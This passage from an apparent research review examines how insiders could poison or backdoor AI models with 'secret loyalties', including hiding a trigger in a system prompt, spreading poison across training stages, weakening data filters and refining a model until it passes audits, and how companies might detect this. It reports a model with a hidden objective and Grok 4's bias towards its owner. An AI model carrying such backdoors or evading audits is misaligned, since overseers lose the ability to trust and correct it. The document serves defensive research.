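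If there is no clean copy of a model to compare it with, a record of its training might serve instead. Banerjee and Aarne explain that verifying training is harder than checking a finished model, because the weights change at every step and so have no fixed checksum. They suggest developing training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly, and storing the weights, the batch of data and the random numbers used at every step. They say this much storage would probably be impractical at present.

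Even a perfect repetition of the training run would detect only some tampering. It would expose unrecorded training examples or a checkpoint that somebody swapped partway through. But if the recorded data contained the poison, the repeated run would produce the same poisoned model. The match would show the auditor that the model came from the recorded data, but the auditor would still have to judge the data itself.

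*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes three situations a company could be in, depending on which defenses it has. In the best, the company prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model or prompt, audits the finished model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. In the middle one, it does the first two but keeps no such record, so a culprit can add training examples without passing them through any filter. In the worst, it only audits the finished model, and customers may be using a different one. The author considers the data record necessary in the long run, and thinks it more likely than not that companies will have one by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because more capable AI would speed up the engineering. In the meantime, the author would put 55% of additional research effort into the middle situation, 40% into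 the best and 5% into the worst, where better auditing techniques can't help.

### Combined routes

A culprit who combines two routes can make each part look harmless. Banerjee and Aarne mention that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor. Someone who read the prompt would see an odd phrase with no obvious purpose, and someone who tested the model without the phrase would see normal behaviour. The coded clause that the October 2025 essay rates highly is similar, because only a model that has learned to read it can understand it. To find such a combination, an auditor has to test the model with the exact prompt and tools customers get.

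An attacker can also spread poisoned data over several stages of training, and according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the attack may look innocent at each stage. If one team checks only the pretraining data and another only the fine-tuning data, both could be right to approve what they saw. To detect the attack, someone would have to examine the two datasets together, or test the model after each stage and compare the results.

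Other combinations start by weakening the defences. Banerjee and Aarne describe an insider who replaces a data filter with a less accurate one or interferes with the filter's training, so that ordinary poisoned data gets through. They propose planting known malicious examples that a working filter should catch. If the examples get through, the company knows something is wrong before it trains on the data. The test doesn't work if the insider knows which examples to expect.

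Combining routes is harder and riskier for the culprit because each step needs its own access and leaves its own record. If a plan has three steps, each with an independent 30% chance of being detected, there is a 66% chance that at least one will be detected (1 − 0.7³). The chances are not independent if one person can alter the records of all three steps.

### When the culprit controls the checks

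Every promising check compared here depends on material that someone has kept, such as an approved prompt, a release history, the training data or the original weights. If an engineer secretly edits a prompt, comparing it with the approved version will reveal the change. But someone senior enough may be able to change the approved version too, and the comparison will then show no difference.

Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence of what concentrated, unaccountable power can lead to. Forethought describes an extreme case in which the leaders of an AI project build military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup.

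Someone who tampers with a model and controls its training logs can destroy evidence by deleting them, without forging anything. Storage costs and users' privacy are legitimate reasons to delete logs early, so an investigator who finds a gap can't tell from the gap alone whether someone deleted the logs for one of these reasons or to hide tampering.

Control over the auditors may be even more useful to an attacker, because a senior insider can decide what they see and how long they have. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that an attacker who knows which tests the auditors use can keep refining the model until it passes them. If colleagues discover the work, the insider can call it safety research, since researchers also build disloyal models for legitimate purposes. The essay gives the example of an employee who claims that transcripts from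 such an experiment accidentally leaked into the training data. It says this story probably wouldn't survive scrutiny, but that depends on someone being free to investigate.

One remedy is for an organisation outside the company to hold a copy of the records. Checksums are easy to deposit this way because they are short and reveal nothing about the model. If the company deposits one for each prompt, dataset and checkpoint when it approves them, nobody inside can later pass off another version as the original. Someone must also keep the original files, because their contents can't be recovered from the checksums. Outside custody also doesn't protect against tampering that happened before the deposit.

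Requiring several people to approve a model addresses an earlier step. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person authorise each new model, that someone independent confirm that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint, and that a log record who approved the model and how it was tested. If the culprit is an executive, the number of approvers matters less than whom they answer to, because three approvers who report to the culprit may add little protection over one. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends "zero-trust" rules that include executives, so that the system checks every access request the same way, whoever makes it.

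Strict approval rules can delay urgent fixes. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the harm from sycophancy, and a rule that delayed every change would have delayed that one. A company could let one person make an urgent change if the system immediately sends a copy to the outside custodian, so that the change takes effect at once but its author cannot hide it afterwards.

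Outside evaluators need access to the inside of the company to use any of these methods. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* draws this lesson from the Anthropic experiment, in which the team that could only query the model failed to find its hidden objective, and notes that most outside auditors have the same limited access. Evaluators with inside access could read the training data, rescore logged answers and confirm that customers receive the model that passed the tests. They could also choose their own samples and keep some tests secret from the company, which would make it harder for an insider to prepare for them.

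Such evaluators would still depend on the company to show them everything, though they could detect missing logs by comparing what they receive with copies held outside the company. Their independence would also depend on who pays them and whether the company can end their access or stop them from publishing. If they may report problems only to the chief executive, they are of little use when the chief executive is responsible for the tampering.

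People who tamper with a model risk their careers and perhaps their freedom, so the threat of punishment can deter them, though it can't prevent accidents of training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that catching a culprit once may stop them from trying again, except when the culprit is a state. If the culprit runs the company, an outsider must be able to impose the penalty and will need better evidence than the model's behaviour. Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's opinions, apparently without anyone having planned it, so a model's bias towards its owner is weak evidence that the owner tampered with it. Records of an unapproved dataset or an altered checkpoint would be much harder to explain as an accident. Anyone who plants a loyalty will probably also want to test whether it worked, which could create more records.
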